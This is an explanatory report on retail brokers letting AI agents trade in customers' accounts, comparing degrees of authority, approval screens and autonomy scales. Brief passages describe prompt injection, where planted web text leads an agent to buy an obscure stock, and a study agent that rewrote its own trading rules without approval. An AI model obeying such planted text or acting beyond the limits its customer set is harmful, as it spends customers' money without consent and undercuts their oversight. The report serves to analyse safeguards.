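# How much authority to give AI agents that trade in customers' brokerage accounts

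## How an AI agent comes to place a trade in a customer's account

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to plan a series of steps and carry them out through other programs, known as tools. Since spring 2026, several retail brokers have let such agents place orders in their customers' accounts. The customer writes an instruction in ordinary English, and the agent turns it into an order and sends that to the broker. The agent has almost nothing to decide when the customer names the stock and the amount, but it chooses the trades itself when the customer states only a goal.

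Each trade involves four parties. The customer owns the money and gives the instruction. The broker holds the account, takes the order and passes it to the market. A model company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs the language model on its own computers. The agent connects that model to the tools it needs, and either the customer or the broker may have set up the agent. The agent has no money or legal standing of its own. Robinhood, the American broker with the best-documented service, makes the customer responsible for the agent's trades.

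Automated investing is older than these agents, but a robo-adviser manages the customer's portfolio for a percentage fee, so the firm chooses the investments. The Information describes one such service, which Robinhood added in 2025. Professional trading algorithms are code that a trading firm's staff wrote and tested for one purpose, whereas a language model interprets each instruction afresh and may handle the same words differently on another day.

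### From "Buy $200 of Ford stock" to a filled order

*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gives "Buy $200 of Ford stock" as an example of the simplest job a customer can set. The agent's model has no direct access to the market, so it goes through the broker, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to call outside services. The broker runs an MCP server, a program that gives the agent a list of tools with a description of each. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the details of the request, the AI application sends them to the server, and the server returns its response as text for the model to use.

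The broker writes the list of tools, and the agent can do only what those tools allow. A version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* from when agents could trade only stocks lists ten tools. Seven look up information, one simulates an order, one places an order and one cancels an order. None moves money out of the account. The agent uses these tools to carry out the Ford instruction as follows.

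1. The application passes the customer's words to the model company's computers, where the model interprets them. "Ford" has to become a ticker symbol, and a search tool supplies it. If the wording is unclear the model may ask the customer a question, though nothing at this stage compels it to.
2. The agent looks up the account's buying power, the current price, and whether Ford shares can trade in fractions, since $200 will rarely buy a whole number of them. An agent that finds too little cash should stop and report back.
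3. The agent can call `review_equity_order`, which simulates the order and returns any warnings, and can show the customer the result. If per-trade approval is on, the order waits here until the customer confirms it.
4. The agent calls `place_equity_order`. Now the broker's own software examines the order and can reject it, for instance because the account lacks the money, the stock has stopped trading or the agent has no right to trade in that account.
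5. The broker routes the order to a trading firm or an exchange. Robinhood charges no commission on stocks, and as The Information explains, it earns money from payments it receives for sending orders on. The exchange can halt trading in a stock, and the customer or the agent can cancel an order that is still open.
6. The trade fills, meaning that a seller has been found and the price is settled. The broker records the purchase and sends the customer's phone a notification, and the agent can look up the result. From here the only way back is to sell the shares, at whatever price they then fetch.

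The customer can also disconnect the agent at any time, which prevents new orders but may not stop one already sent. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested the broker's own agent before its release, states that pausing the agent does not cancel an order Robinhood has already received.

These stopping points differ greatly in strength. The first two steps depend on the model detecting a problem. The simulation helps only if the agent runs it, and Robinhood lists it as a separate tool without making it a condition of placing the order. The broker's check in the fourth step is a hard limit, meaning that software outside the model rejects a breaching order regardless of the model's output. But this check compares the order only with the account and the rules, not with what the customer meant. If the model entered $2,000 instead of $200 and the account held $2,000,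 the order would pass. A lower ceiling would catch that mistake, and some brokers let customers set one. Roberts reports a limit on how much Robinhood's in-app agents can trade at a time, and Webull, according to Finder's *Best Agentic Trading Platforms for 2026*, lets customers cap the size of an order and name the securities an agent may trade.

The Ford instruction also doesn't specify the type of order. A market order buys or sells at once at the best price available. A limit order trades only at a stated price or better, and may never fill. A stop order becomes a market order once the price reaches a stated level, so investors often use it to sell a falling stock. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says the agent can use the different order types available. "Buy $200 of Ford stock" names no price, so the natural reading is a market order. During trading hours, that order would normally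 fill almost immediately, leaving hardly any time to cancel. A customer who cares about the price has to include it in the instruction.

### Outside agents and in-app agents

When Robinhood opened its accounts to agents in May, customers had to supply their own agent. On a desktop computer, a customer picks an AI application such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, pastes in the address of Robinhood's MCP server, logs in to Robinhood to authorise the connection, and then opens an account for the agent. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a product vice president at Robinhood, told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted early adopters "to bring their own tools" and hoped to learn from them. The arrangement also saved Robinhood money, since the customer or the AI provider pays to run the model.

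The in-app agent removes the technical work. The customer names the agent, chooses a model and types instructions in the Robinhood app. In the demonstration Roberts describes, the customer could choose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol, or Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Robinhood planned to offer Luna free until the end of the year and to charge for the others by use. It also advertises "Loops", which would let an agent research and trade on a schedule or continuously, but its product page still listed them as "coming soon" at the end of October.

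Robinhood's in-app agent runs on a language model that belongs to another company. According to the employee-testing terms, Robinhood supplies the rest of the agent, which consists of tools, skills (ready-made instructions for particular tasks) and a memory of the customer's holdings and earlier conversations. Prompts and account data go to the model company's systems (Anthropic's in the test version) under a contract that forbids the company to train its models on them. No such contract between the broker and the model company covers an outside agent, and Robinhood (2026) warned at the launch that data shared with an AI provider leaves Robinhood's security environment and falls under that provider's terms.

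Other brokers use "in-app" for AI with a more limited role. According to Finder, the AI at Public and SoFi helps the customer write a strategy in plain language, the customer reviews it, and the broker's system then runs it as written. The language model is used before the first trade, and at SoFi fixed rules place the orders after that.

### The dedicated account

Robinhood lets the agent trade only in a dedicated account, which the customer opens alongside an existing individual account and funds with as much money as they want the agent to have. Because Robinhood does not control outside agents, it has to enforce this restriction on its own side of the connection. Even an agent that misreads its instructions therefore cannot sell the shares in the customer's main account.

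An outside agent can, however, read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances, positions, order history and watchlists. To judge whether a customer owns too many technology stocks, for example, the agent has to know everything the customer owns. The dedicated account limits the money the agent can trade with but does not protect the customer's privacy. Prompt injection, in which an agent treats text planted in material it reads as an instruction, could in principle make the agent use its access against the customer.

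A customer can sometimes lose more than the deposit. According to the employee-testing terms, dedicated accounts may trade on margin, meaning with money borrowed from the broker, and losses can then exceed the initial investment. If an account only buys stocks with its own cash, the customer can lose no more than the deposit.

Not every broker has a separate account for agents. Webull doesn't, according to Finder. Interactive Brokers announced an "AI Partition" in a press release of 21 October, which the customer funds from the main account without opening a new one. A connected AI can submit orders in the partition without the customer approving each one. The broker's older AI connection only drafts instructions, which the customer then reviews and submits.

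### Launches and adoption

The services arrived within about seven months.

| Date (2026) | Broker | What opened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Public | Agents that customers build in the app, for selected members | Finder |
| April, announced 11 June | Webull | Outside agents through MCP | Finder |
| 27 May | Robinhood | Outside agents through MCP, at first for stocks only | Robinhood |
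| 27 May | moomoo | Outside agents through its own connection software | Finder |
| 23 June | SoFi | Composer, which turns plain language into automated rules | Finder |
| 29 September | Robinhood | In-app agents | Roberts |
| 15 October | Charles Schwab | Pilot connecting one AI model | EconoTimes |
| 21 October | Interactive Brokers | Outside agents trading without approval of each order | Interactive Brokers |

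The dates for Public, Webull, moomoo and SoFi are second-hand, from a comparison site that earns money from some of the firms it features. According to Roberts, the crypto exchange Coinbase and the broker eToro were also letting customers connect agents through MCP by late September. He says Public was too, but Finder lists it as closed to outside agents.

Schwab is the most cautious of the large firms so far. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) reports that the broker, which held $13.33 trillion of client assets at the end of September, controls the login itself, does not let the model move client money, and blocks unauthorised agents that try to sign in as clients. The report does not make clear whether the connected model may place orders.

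Only Robinhood's adoption can be tracked over time, and all the figures come from the company. It had more than 70,000 agent accounts in early July, according to The Information, and more than 150,000 customers with such accounts by late September, according to Roberts. Finder's *Robinhood Agentic Accounts* later reported about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trading. Finder does not date the customer figure and cites the same source for it as for Robinhood's announcements at its September summit, so the increase from 150,000 to 200,000 may reflect a difference in counting more than growth. Either number is under 1 percent of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers.

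On Robinhood's earnings call of 27 October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said agentic accounts held more than $250 million, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Robinhood's customers hold nearly $400 billion on the platform. Spread over 200,000 customers, the $250 million comes to about $1,250 each. That amount fits what Fatehpuria told The Information in July, which was that some people used the accounts mainly for research and others were setting agents against each other, or against themselves, to see which did better.

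Roberts reports that in late September agents were "transacting" on Robinhood's platform nearly 30 million times a day. These can hardly all be trades. Even if the whole $1.6 billion had been traded on one such day, the average trade would have been about $53, and the service had already been open for four months. The figure probably counts every call to a tool, including each request for a price or a balance, so it is a poor measure of how often agents buy and sell.

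## What separates one degree of authority from another

A degree of authority is how much of a trading decision the customer has left to the agent. The Ford instruction leaves the agent very little to decide, since even the time of the trade is implied. Classifying an instruction requires knowing who chooses the asset, size and time of the trade, whether the customer consents before each trade or once in advance, and what the agent cannot do regardless of its model's output.

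Suppose a customer puts $1,000 into an agent's account and wants to own shares in chip makers. Under per-trade approval, the agent proposes an order, say $100 of Nvidia, and doesn't send it until the customer confirms. Even if the agent did all the research and picked the stock, the customer can refuse the trade.

Under conditional automation, the customer sets the trade and its trigger in advance, for example $100 of Nvidia if the price drops to $150. The system places the order when the trigger occurs. The Ford instruction with approvals off is the simplest version, where the trigger is "now".

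Under pre-approved strategy parameters, the customer approves aims and limits, and the agent chooses trades within them. For example, the agent might buy shares in any of five named chip makers, up to $100 a trade and $300 a week, whenever it judges the price attractive.

Under full delegation, the customer gives a goal such as "make this grow", and the agent chooses and places the trades. Only the money in the account and the broker's general rules limit its trades.

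| Degree | Who chooses asset, size and moment | When the customer consents | What the agent cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-trade approval | The agent proposes, the customer decides | Before each trade | Send an order the customer has not confirmed |
| Conditional automation | The customer | Once, to a specific trade and trigger | Place a different trade, or act before the trigger |
| Pre-approved strategy parameters | The agent, within the customer's limits | Once, to the limits and aims | Exceed the limits |
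| Full delegation | The agent | Once, to the goal | Exceed the account's buying power or break the broker's rules |

Conditional automation ends where the agent has something to choose. If two people with the same instruction and the same price data would always place the same order, the customer has made the decision and the software only carries it out. If they could reasonably disagree, the agent is exercising judgement, and the customer has granted it at least the degree of authority called pre-approved strategy parameters.

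An agent's degree of authority depends on more than whether it has limits. Finder reports that Webull requires manual confirmation of every order in addition to its caps, which amounts to per-trade approval with limits added. Consent also has to come before the order, so a phone alert about a filled order doesn't count as approval. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, an agent that asks only after an irreversible action is merely notifying the customer.

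The last column of the table covers only hard limits. An instruction from the customer such as "never spend more than $100" influences the model but does not prevent it from spending more. An approval requirement may not be a hard limit either. In its guide for outside agents, Robinhood warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. At the May launch, Robinhood (2026) promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", while customers could require their approval for every purchase on the agent's credit card. Going by that announcement, customers could control card purchases more strictly than stock orders.

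### Authority and capability

An agent's capability is what it could do without restrictions. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it work without the user, and argue that developers can set it separately from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a limited one has a lot if it does simple calculations in the background all day without supervision.

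An agent's autonomy is separate from the range of tools it has. In a brokerage account, that range stays the same under all four degrees of authority unless the broker changes it.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned the distinction into a procedure at ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. Reviewers first rate what a system can do, from C1 to C5, and that rating caps the authority it may receive, from A1 to A5. If the risk at the cap is unacceptable, they lower the authority until the risk is acceptable.

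One of the company's systems finds gaps in drilling data, works out the cause and can start the repair. Reviewers rated it C4 but allow it only A3, with a person approving consequential steps, because a careless repair could corrupt other data. Another system analyses field reports and equipment drawings. It could act on its findings (C3) but only advises engineers (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the part is down the well. Both examples come from the company. They show that the separation is workable, but Zheng and colleagues did not measure whether it prevented harm.

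A retail customer goes through no such review. A stronger model may do better research, but it doesn't gain authority as a result. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* doesn't describe anything that would stop a customer from giving a weak model unrestricted authority.

### Where published scales draw the lines

Several groups have published scales of autonomy. They broadly agree that the range runs from a person working with an AI's help to an AI working alone, but they divide the middle differently, partly because they wrote for different purposes.

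Feng and colleagues sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only read the log and press an emergency stop. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and can list in advance which actions count as consequential. A customer who lists every order has per-trade approval, while one who lists only orders above $500 lets the agent make smaller trades by itself.

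*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) uses four levels of authority: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. In trading, these correspond to retrieving market data, proposing trades, submitting approved orders, and executing and adapting trades without approval. Han focuses on the evidence a financial firm must keep to explain a decision later. The firm must keep more of it as the agent's authority grows, even if the model stays the same. The scale has only one level for agents that act without approval, so it doesn't distinguish an agent with a narrow mandate from one with broad discretion.

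*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce conducted by AI agents, makes finer distinctions between degrees of authority. A Level 0 agent only advises. A Level 1 agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. A Level 2 agent can carry out a broad range of transactions within policy constraints, and people review its work periodically. At Level 3, people set only high-level goals and constraints. An agent that trades within pre-approved strategy parameters could be at Level 1 or Level 2, depending mainly on how wide the limits are.

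*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes tiers for banks and other financial firms that also depend on who takes over when the agent cannot continue. At T2 a person approves every material action. At T3 the agent handles the whole task and calls a person when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4 it acts without approval, and software blocks any action outside its bounds. If nobody has specified the bounds, the system gets no tier and is labelled U, for "unprofiled".

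The table matches these scales to the four degrees. The matches are approximate, since none of the authors wrote specifically for retail brokerage accounts.

| Scale | Per-trade approval | Conditional automation | Pre-approved strategy parameters | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Operator to approver, depending on who plans | No clear place | Approver or observer | Observer |
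| Han | Act with approval | Act autonomously, unless approving the rule counts | Act autonomously | Act autonomously |
| Mao and colleagues | Between Levels 0 and 1 | No clear place | Level 1 or 2 | Level 3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 | No clear place | A4 | A4 or A5 |
| Hsu and colleagues | T2 | T4 | T3 or T4 | T4 or U |

Conditional automation fits these scales worst because most of them measure how involved a person is while the system works. A customer who has set a fixed rule is absent when the order goes out, which looks like high autonomy, but that customer has already made every choice. Mao and colleagues exclude fixed-rule bots from their definition of an autonomous financial agent, along with tools that need human confirmation.

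For the same reason, the four degrees do not form a strict ranking. An agent under per-trade approval may choose every stock it proposes, whereas software running a fixed rule chooses nothing. More authority also does not always mean more risk. Hsu and colleagues point out that a well-built T4 system may be safer than a T3 system that relies on an inattentive person.

Looser labels can also mislead. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* sorts broker launches into read-only, human-approved and autonomous, categories that don't show how wide an autonomous agent's limits are. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) uses "bounded autonomy" for agents that help with signals, order preparation and post-trade analysis, and contrasts this with large-scale autonomous trading. The term could be mistaken for trading within pre-approved strategy parameters.

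### Instructions near the boundaries

Robinhood's sample instructions include buying $100 of a specific stock each time its price falls 2% in a day, according to Money. The customer has chosen the stock, the amount and the trigger, so this is conditional automation if someone has also settled how to measure the fall (from the previous close or from the day's high) and whether a second 2% fall on the same day triggers another purchase. If these details are left to the model each time, the agent still has some choice.

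The instruction "Rebalance to 20% and 80%" leaves the timing open. Suppose the customer has named two funds, the account holds $1,000, and the fund with the 20% target has grown to $250. Restoring the split means selling $50 of that fund and buying $50 of the other, so the assets and amounts follow from arithmetic. Adding "on the first trading day of each month" would make the instruction conditional automation. If the agent decides when to rebalance, it is working within pre-approved strategy parameters, though very narrow ones.

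In another of Robinhood's sample instructions, the customer asks the agent to rebalance so that no stock exceeds 20% of the holdings. If one stock makes up $260 of a $1,000 account, the agent has to sell $60 of it. The instruction doesn't specify what to do with the proceeds, so the agent might also choose what to buy next.

The instruction "Look for opportunities overnight, at most $500 a trade" lets the agent choose the asset, the timing, and any size up to the cap. If the broker's software enforces the cap, this technically counts as pre-approved strategy parameters. But the customer hasn't limited the number of trades or the total, so ten purchases could commit all the money in a $5,000 account by morning. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the general problem of streams of small actions that each carry low stakes but could have severe consequences combined.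 If the $500 cap appears only in the prompt, the customer has fully delegated the trading.

An agent can also write the rule, as the AI at Public does. If the rule fixes the asset, size and trigger, and the customer approves it, it is conditional automation, whoever drafted it. That classification no longer applies if the agent can rewrite the rule without asking the customer.

Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, describes a personal trading agent that changed its own strategies, first with its operator's approval and then without it. The agent used live market prices but no real money, and its only operator was also an author of the paper. Each night it reviewed its day and proposed changes. For two and a half weeks the operator had to approve them, and accepted four of six. For the next five weeks the changes took effect without approval, 56 in all. The agent added 19 rules in those five weeks,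 and the operator later removed 11 of them, a median of eight days after the agent added them. The removals show that the operator had not settled on those rules in advance, though they do not prove that the rules were bad.

During those five weeks the rules still ran as fixed code, but the agent could now change them. It was therefore choosing trades within wider limits, which amounts to pre-approved strategy parameters. It could not change the setting that determined whether an order needed the operator's approval. Each strategy had its own setting, so one could wait for approval while another traded automatically. A customer can likewise grant different degrees of authority for different instructions in the same account.

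### When the setting and the practice differ

A customer may approve limits so wide that they never restrict the agent. A $5,000 cap on each order does nothing in an account that holds $1,250 and cannot borrow. The settings page would show pre-approved strategy parameters, but the agent would have the same freedom as under full delegation.

A mistake can have the same effect. One strategy in Zhang's system was meant to stop adding to a holding when it reached certain percentages of the portfolio. The rule required the figure to be below 12, meaning 12%, but the system recorded percentages as decimals, so 20% was 0.2. Even a holding that filled the whole portfolio would have been recorded as 1 and passed. The agent found the error in its nightly review, and the operator approved a correction.

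A limit that has never rejected an order may be broken, or the agent may have stayed within it. Sending a test order that ought to fail, in a simulated account, would show which. Hsu and colleagues apply a similar standard to financial firms, rejecting a firm's claim about a control if the control appears in the documents but not in the running system.

Actual authority can also be smaller than it appears. Four of Zhang's strategies spent days in draft status, so the system was not monitoring them and their stop-losses, the rules for selling after a fall, were inactive. Every screen displayed the strategies normally, and the operator believed that conditional automation was protecting the holdings.

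The most familiar mismatch is a customer who approves every proposal without reading it. Before placing a system with an approval setting at T2, Hsu and colleagues would examine how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch deliberately planted errors, which software stops before they cause harm. If the records show that people approve by reflex, they classify the system as T3. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) takes a similar view of people who click "approve" without exercising judgement, and adds that someone who actually monitors a system without approving each decision may oversee it better.

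A customer who approves every order without checking it has in practice let the agent choose the asset, the size and roughly when to trade. This still differs somewhat from full delegation, provided the broker's software holds each order until the customer approves it. The agent can trade only as fast as the customer approves orders, and an order it proposes at 3 a.m. waits until the customer wakes up.

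## Approval of each trade by the customer

Per-trade approval lets the customer review each order before it reaches the market. This protects the customer only if the screen shows the actual order, the customer alone can approve it, and the customer reads the screen before approving.

### From proposal to confirmation

The older AI connection at Interactive Brokers is a simple example. A customer might ask Claude or ChatGPT for a limit order to buy 100 shares of a company at $50. The model drafts the instruction, which Interactive Brokers displays in a separate tab of its trading platform. The customer can edit or discard the instruction, and it becomes a live order only if the customer submits it.

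Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* includes a sample prompt for having the model show the account, whether the order is to buy or sell, the quantity, the order type, the limit price, the estimated value and the available cash. Any confirmation screen could use the same list. The estimated value especially helps beginners, because prices and quantities can mislead. For example, a standard US stock option covers 100 shares, so one contract quoted at $2 costs $200.

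An approval screen is more reliable if the broker fills it in directly from the pending order. If the agent asks "Shall I buy $200 of Ford?" in a chat window, the model has written the question, and the order it then sends may not match. Robinhood's order simulation for outside agents has this weakness because the result goes back to the model. Unless the AI application displays the tool's output itself, the customer sees only the model's description of the result.

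The confirmation also has to come from the customer. An agent that controls the customer's computer could in principle click the approval button itself, so a broker may ask for something the agent doesn't have, such as a password. Moomoo tells customers in its terms to enter their password by hand through OpenD, the program that links their AI to the broker. A customer who gives the agent that password lets it approve its own orders. Entering a password counts as per-trade approval only if it releases a single order rather than unlocking trading for a whole session.

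Proposals also go out of date. *MCP & CLI for AI agents*, a product page of the German broker Scalable Capital, suggests asking an agent to set the limit on a Siemens buy order 5% below the current asking price. If that price is €200, the agent proposes a limit of €190. If the customer confirms an hour later, when the asking price has dropped to €196, the limit is only about 3% below it. To prevent this, a broker could let proposals expire after a few minutes, or recalculate them and ask again. Neither Scalable Capital's page nor Robinhood's product page gives a time limit for proposals.

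### Defaults at Scalable Capital, moomoo and Robinhood

Scalable Capital promises that customers approve orders before execution and that agents never handle payments. According to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*, customers must explicitly confirm every trade and every savings plan. A savings plan repeats the same purchase, so one confirmation authorizes a series of trades, and the plan then runs as conditional automation. Scalable Capital doesn't specify on its page how customers prove their identity when they approve, such as whether they need a second device. It offers read-only, restricted and full access but doesn't explain there whether the choice affects approvals.

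Moomoo advertises an "always on" assistant with automated triggers but requires the user to confirm execution, so a trigger that fires at night can propose a trade but not execute it. AAP's *Moomoo launches API Skills facility, a first in Australia and New Zealand* reports that every instruction from an agent needs manual authorisation secured by a password. *Best Brokers For AI Agent Trading In 2026* (2026), a comparison that earns commission from brokers, lists moomoo's approval as "usually manual", but its review says every trade needs confirmation. It describes no exceptions, so "usually" may just be loose wording.

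Robinhood's default protection is weaker for outside agents, over which it has less control, than for its own in-app agents. It turns approvals on by default for in-app agents, and the customer can turn them off. Finder reported in November that Robinhood was still rolling out approvals for outside agents and that not all customers had them. Customers without the setting can tell their agent to ask first, but the agent could still trade without asking.

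| Connection | Starting position | How the customer confirms | Trading without approval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable Capital, outside agents | Customer approves every order | Method not specified | None described | Scalable Capital, PYMNTS |
| moomoo, outside agents | Customer approves every order | Password entered by hand | None described | AAP, Moomoo |
| Robinhood, in-app agents | Approvals on | Review before the agent places the trade | Possible if the customer turns approvals off | Robinhood |
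| Robinhood, outside agents | Approval setting not yet available to everyone | Agent shows the order details if told to | Possible if the customer tells the agent not to ask | Finder |
| Interactive Brokers, older connection | Customer submits every order | Review in the trading platform | None | Interactive Brokers |

Under Robinhood's employee-testing terms, turning approvals back on affects only new orders, just as pausing the agent does.

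### What a confirmation can catch

Approval works best when the customer already knows what the order should look like. A customer who asked for $200 of Ford and reads the screen will notice an order for $2,000, which the broker's own check could miss. They will also notice if the agent has picked a company with a similar name or is selling instead of buying.

Approval can also stop trades the customer never wanted. Suppose a web page contains planted text telling the agent to buy an obscure stock. Even if the agent obeys, the purchase won't go through unless the customer confirms it. The protection is weaker if the agent gives the customer a persuasive reason to buy, because the planted text may have influenced that reason too.

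Requiring approval for each trade does not protect customers when the agent fails to propose one. For example, a customer might ask the agent to report any stock that falls 15% below its purchase price, so they can decide whether to sell. If the agent misses one, the customer gets no approval request and may not find out until the loss is much larger.

### Approving out of habit

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 trades and 20 of them are faulty. A customer who catches 80% of the faulty trades approves 4 of them, while one who catches 30% approves 14. These catch rates are only illustrative. Attention is hard to maintain when faults are this rare, because a customer who approves every trade without reading it is still right 98% of the time and may go weeks without any sign that something is wrong.

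Careful review also takes time. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 proposals take more than eight hours, compared with 50 minutes at three seconds each. If the extra time raises the catch rate from 30% to 80%, it stops ten more faulty trades. If each would have cost $20, the customer saves $200 for seven and a half hours of extra work, or about $27 an hour. Skimming may be reasonable with the small sums that most people seem to give their agents, but it becomes dangerous when one fault is much larger than the rest.

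An agent that runs on a schedule could reach that number quickly. In the pre-release version that Robinhood's employees tested, the agent could run a task as often as once a minute, although in November Finder still listed scheduled runs as coming soon for customers. A US trading day has 390 minutes, so if customers could run a task every minute and one run in twenty led to a proposal, they would have about 20 proposals to review each day and would reach 1,000 in roughly ten weeks.

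Hsu and colleagues base their concern about reflexive approval on research that includes experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and studies of how well drivers take back control from automated cars. They conclude that people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged, and that the quality of their approvals depends on workload, interface design, familiarity and time.

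Hsu and colleagues give no error rates from these experiments, and driving is an imperfect comparison because a driver may have only seconds to react, whereas a customer can usually take as long as they like over an order. The research therefore supports expecting retail customers' attention to decline, but it doesn't show what share of bad orders they would catch.

Evidence from people who use trading agents is still anecdotal. In a comment on Interactive Brokers' *Talk to Your Portfolio*, a customer who had used Claude to enter orders for 42 stocks asked for a button to review and submit them all at once, instead of clicking on each one. The request shows how quickly individual confirmations become a chore, though the customer may still have been checking each order.

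Approving a whole list at once still counts as per-trade approval if the screen shows every order before the customer confirms. This saves clicks, but the customer can easily miss a wrong quantity on one line out of 42. According to *Best Brokers For AI Agent Trading In 2026*, eToro customers can approve a proposed mix of stocks and funds before the agent places the trades. If the customer sees only the percentages, the agent works out the individual orders after the approval.

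The operator in Zhang's experiment accepted only four of the agent's six proposals, but six in two and a half weeks is a light load. A customer who receives 20 a day may behave very differently. Brokers are best placed to find out because they can record what customers do on their confirmation screens, but neither Robinhood's nor Scalable Capital's product page reports how many proposals customers reject.

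### Measuring the quality of approval

Hsu and colleagues look at the distribution of approval latency, the time a person takes to approve a proposal, to tell careful review from reflexive approval. An average can hide the difference. A customer who approves nine orders in three seconds each and takes four and a half minutes over the tenth averages about 30 seconds, the same as someone who spends 30 seconds on every order. On a phone, the broker should start the clock when the customer opens the proposal, because otherwise the time a notification sits unread would be counted as review.

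Edit and rejection rates are hard to interpret without knowing how good the proposals were. In the example of 1,000 proposals, a perfect reviewer would reject only the 20 faulty ones, or 2%. A customer who rejected 2% at random would have the same rejection rate but would catch almost none of the faulty proposals.

A tester can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting faulty proposals, because the tester knows which ones are wrong. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers reject or correct.

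The test needs many planted errors to be precise. If a customer catches 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 44% to 97%, compared with about 71% to 87% if the customer catches 80 out of 100. Few customers would put up with 100 planted errors, but a broker could plant a few for each of many customers and estimate the average catch rate. The average would show whether the broker's confirmation screen works in general, but not whether a particular customer pays attention.

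Hsu and colleagues designed the test for financial firms, where reviewing proposals can be part of an employee's job. A retail broker would have to take more care, because a customer who sees a planted proposal to sell a stock might sell the same stock in another account before learning that it was a test. The broker would therefore need to get the customer's consent beforehand and reveal each test immediately afterwards.

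Hsu and colleagues would also ask whether the screen showed what the action would affect and what would follow from it, and would check the quality of a sample of reviews. If attention slips, they suggest forcing the reviewer to engage when specific hazards arise. In a brokerage app, the customer might have to type in the amount of an unusually large order. The broker could also ask for approval only in exceptional cases, but then the agent would place the other orders without approval.

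Hsu and colleagues note that only approval logs from the system in actual use can show whether people are reviewing its proposals properly. Even a very good test of the agent cannot replace these logs. A broker whose customers confirm orders in another company's chat window may not have complete logs.

### Judging whether the trade is a good idea

A customer can usually tell whether an order matches an instruction, but judging whether the trade makes sense is much harder. One of Scalable Capital's sample prompts asks the agent to work out how much to save each month to reach €25,000 in ten years at a 7% annual return, and then to prepare a savings plan. A customer can check the answer, about €145 a month, with a calculator, but reaching €25,000 depends on earning the 7%. At 4%, the same payments would grow to only about €21,300. A confirmation screen that showed the correct fund and monthly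 amount would not reveal that risk.

When the agent chooses the trade, the customer may have little basis for judging it except the agent's explanation. The explanation is a poor check on the proposal because both come from the same model. If the model mistakes last year's earnings for this year's, it may propose buying the stock and cite those earnings as the reason. The explanation would be consistent with the proposal, and the customer would discover the error only by looking up the company's accounts.

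*Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), guidance from the law firm Debevoise for brokers and investment advisers, advises these professionals to do this kind of checking. They are advised to compare the AI's factual claims with primary sources, consider recording their own reasons for a recommendation, and pause if they don't understand how the AI reached its conclusion. The guidance also warns that asking the model for its sources is not enough, because many models cannot identify exactly which information they relied on.

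Retail customers rarely have this training or a colleague to give a second opinion. Even so, Moomoo tells them in its terms to "rigorously and independently verify" an agent's strategies, code and instructions before execution. Customers who use an agent because they can't write trading code probably can't check the code it writes.

A more informative confirmation screen would help with some of these judgements. Debevoise describes a professional overruling an AI because its picks would concentrate too much of a client's money in one area. A retail customer could make the same decision if the screen showed not only the price and quantity but also that the purchase would raise chip makers' share of the portfolio from 30% to 45%.

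Customers also know things about their own lives that the agent may not. Someone who needs the money for a house deposit in March can reject a risky trade without knowing anything about the company. Approval lets them do this even if they forgot to mention the house when they set up the agent.

### The cost of waiting

While a proposal waits for approval, the price can move. Volatility is the usual measure of how much a price varies, expressed as the standard deviation of its changes over a year. For price changes that are independent of each other, it grows with the square root of time. A US trading year has about 252 days of six and a half hours, which makes 3,276 half-hours. For a stock with 40% annual volatility, the standard deviation over 30 minutes is therefore

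40% ÷ √3,276 ≈ 0.7%

or $14 on a $2,000 order. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the price moves by less than that in about two out of three half-hours. It can move much further when news arrives.

That $14 measures uncertainty. The average cost of waiting may be close to zero, because the price sometimes falls while the customer is deciding. If the gains and losses from waiting are independent, they would largely cancel out over 100 orders of $2,000 each. The standard deviation of the total would be $140, or 0.07% of the $200,000 traded.

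Waiting for approval has a predictable cost only if the agent can predict which way the price is about to move. Suppose its purchases would gain 0.5% on average in the first half-hour and nothing extra after that. Waiting 30 minutes would then cost an average of $10 on a $2,000 order, or $1,000 over 100 such orders. A customer who believes the agent can do this has a good reason to dislike approvals, but should first ask for evidence of it.

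Debevoise makes the argument about speed on behalf of professional investors. It expects AI tools to analyse data continuously and make time-sensitive recommendations as they become cheaper and more powerful. People would then struggle to review a trade before the opportunity lost its value or competitors with similar tools acted on it.

The argument is weaker for retail customers. Someone who invests monthly for ten years, or rebalances a portfolio every quarter, gains little from trading at 10:00 instead of 10:30. If an opportunity does disappear within minutes, the customer's agent is also competing with professional firms that have faster systems and better data, and it would still be at a disadvantage without the approval step.

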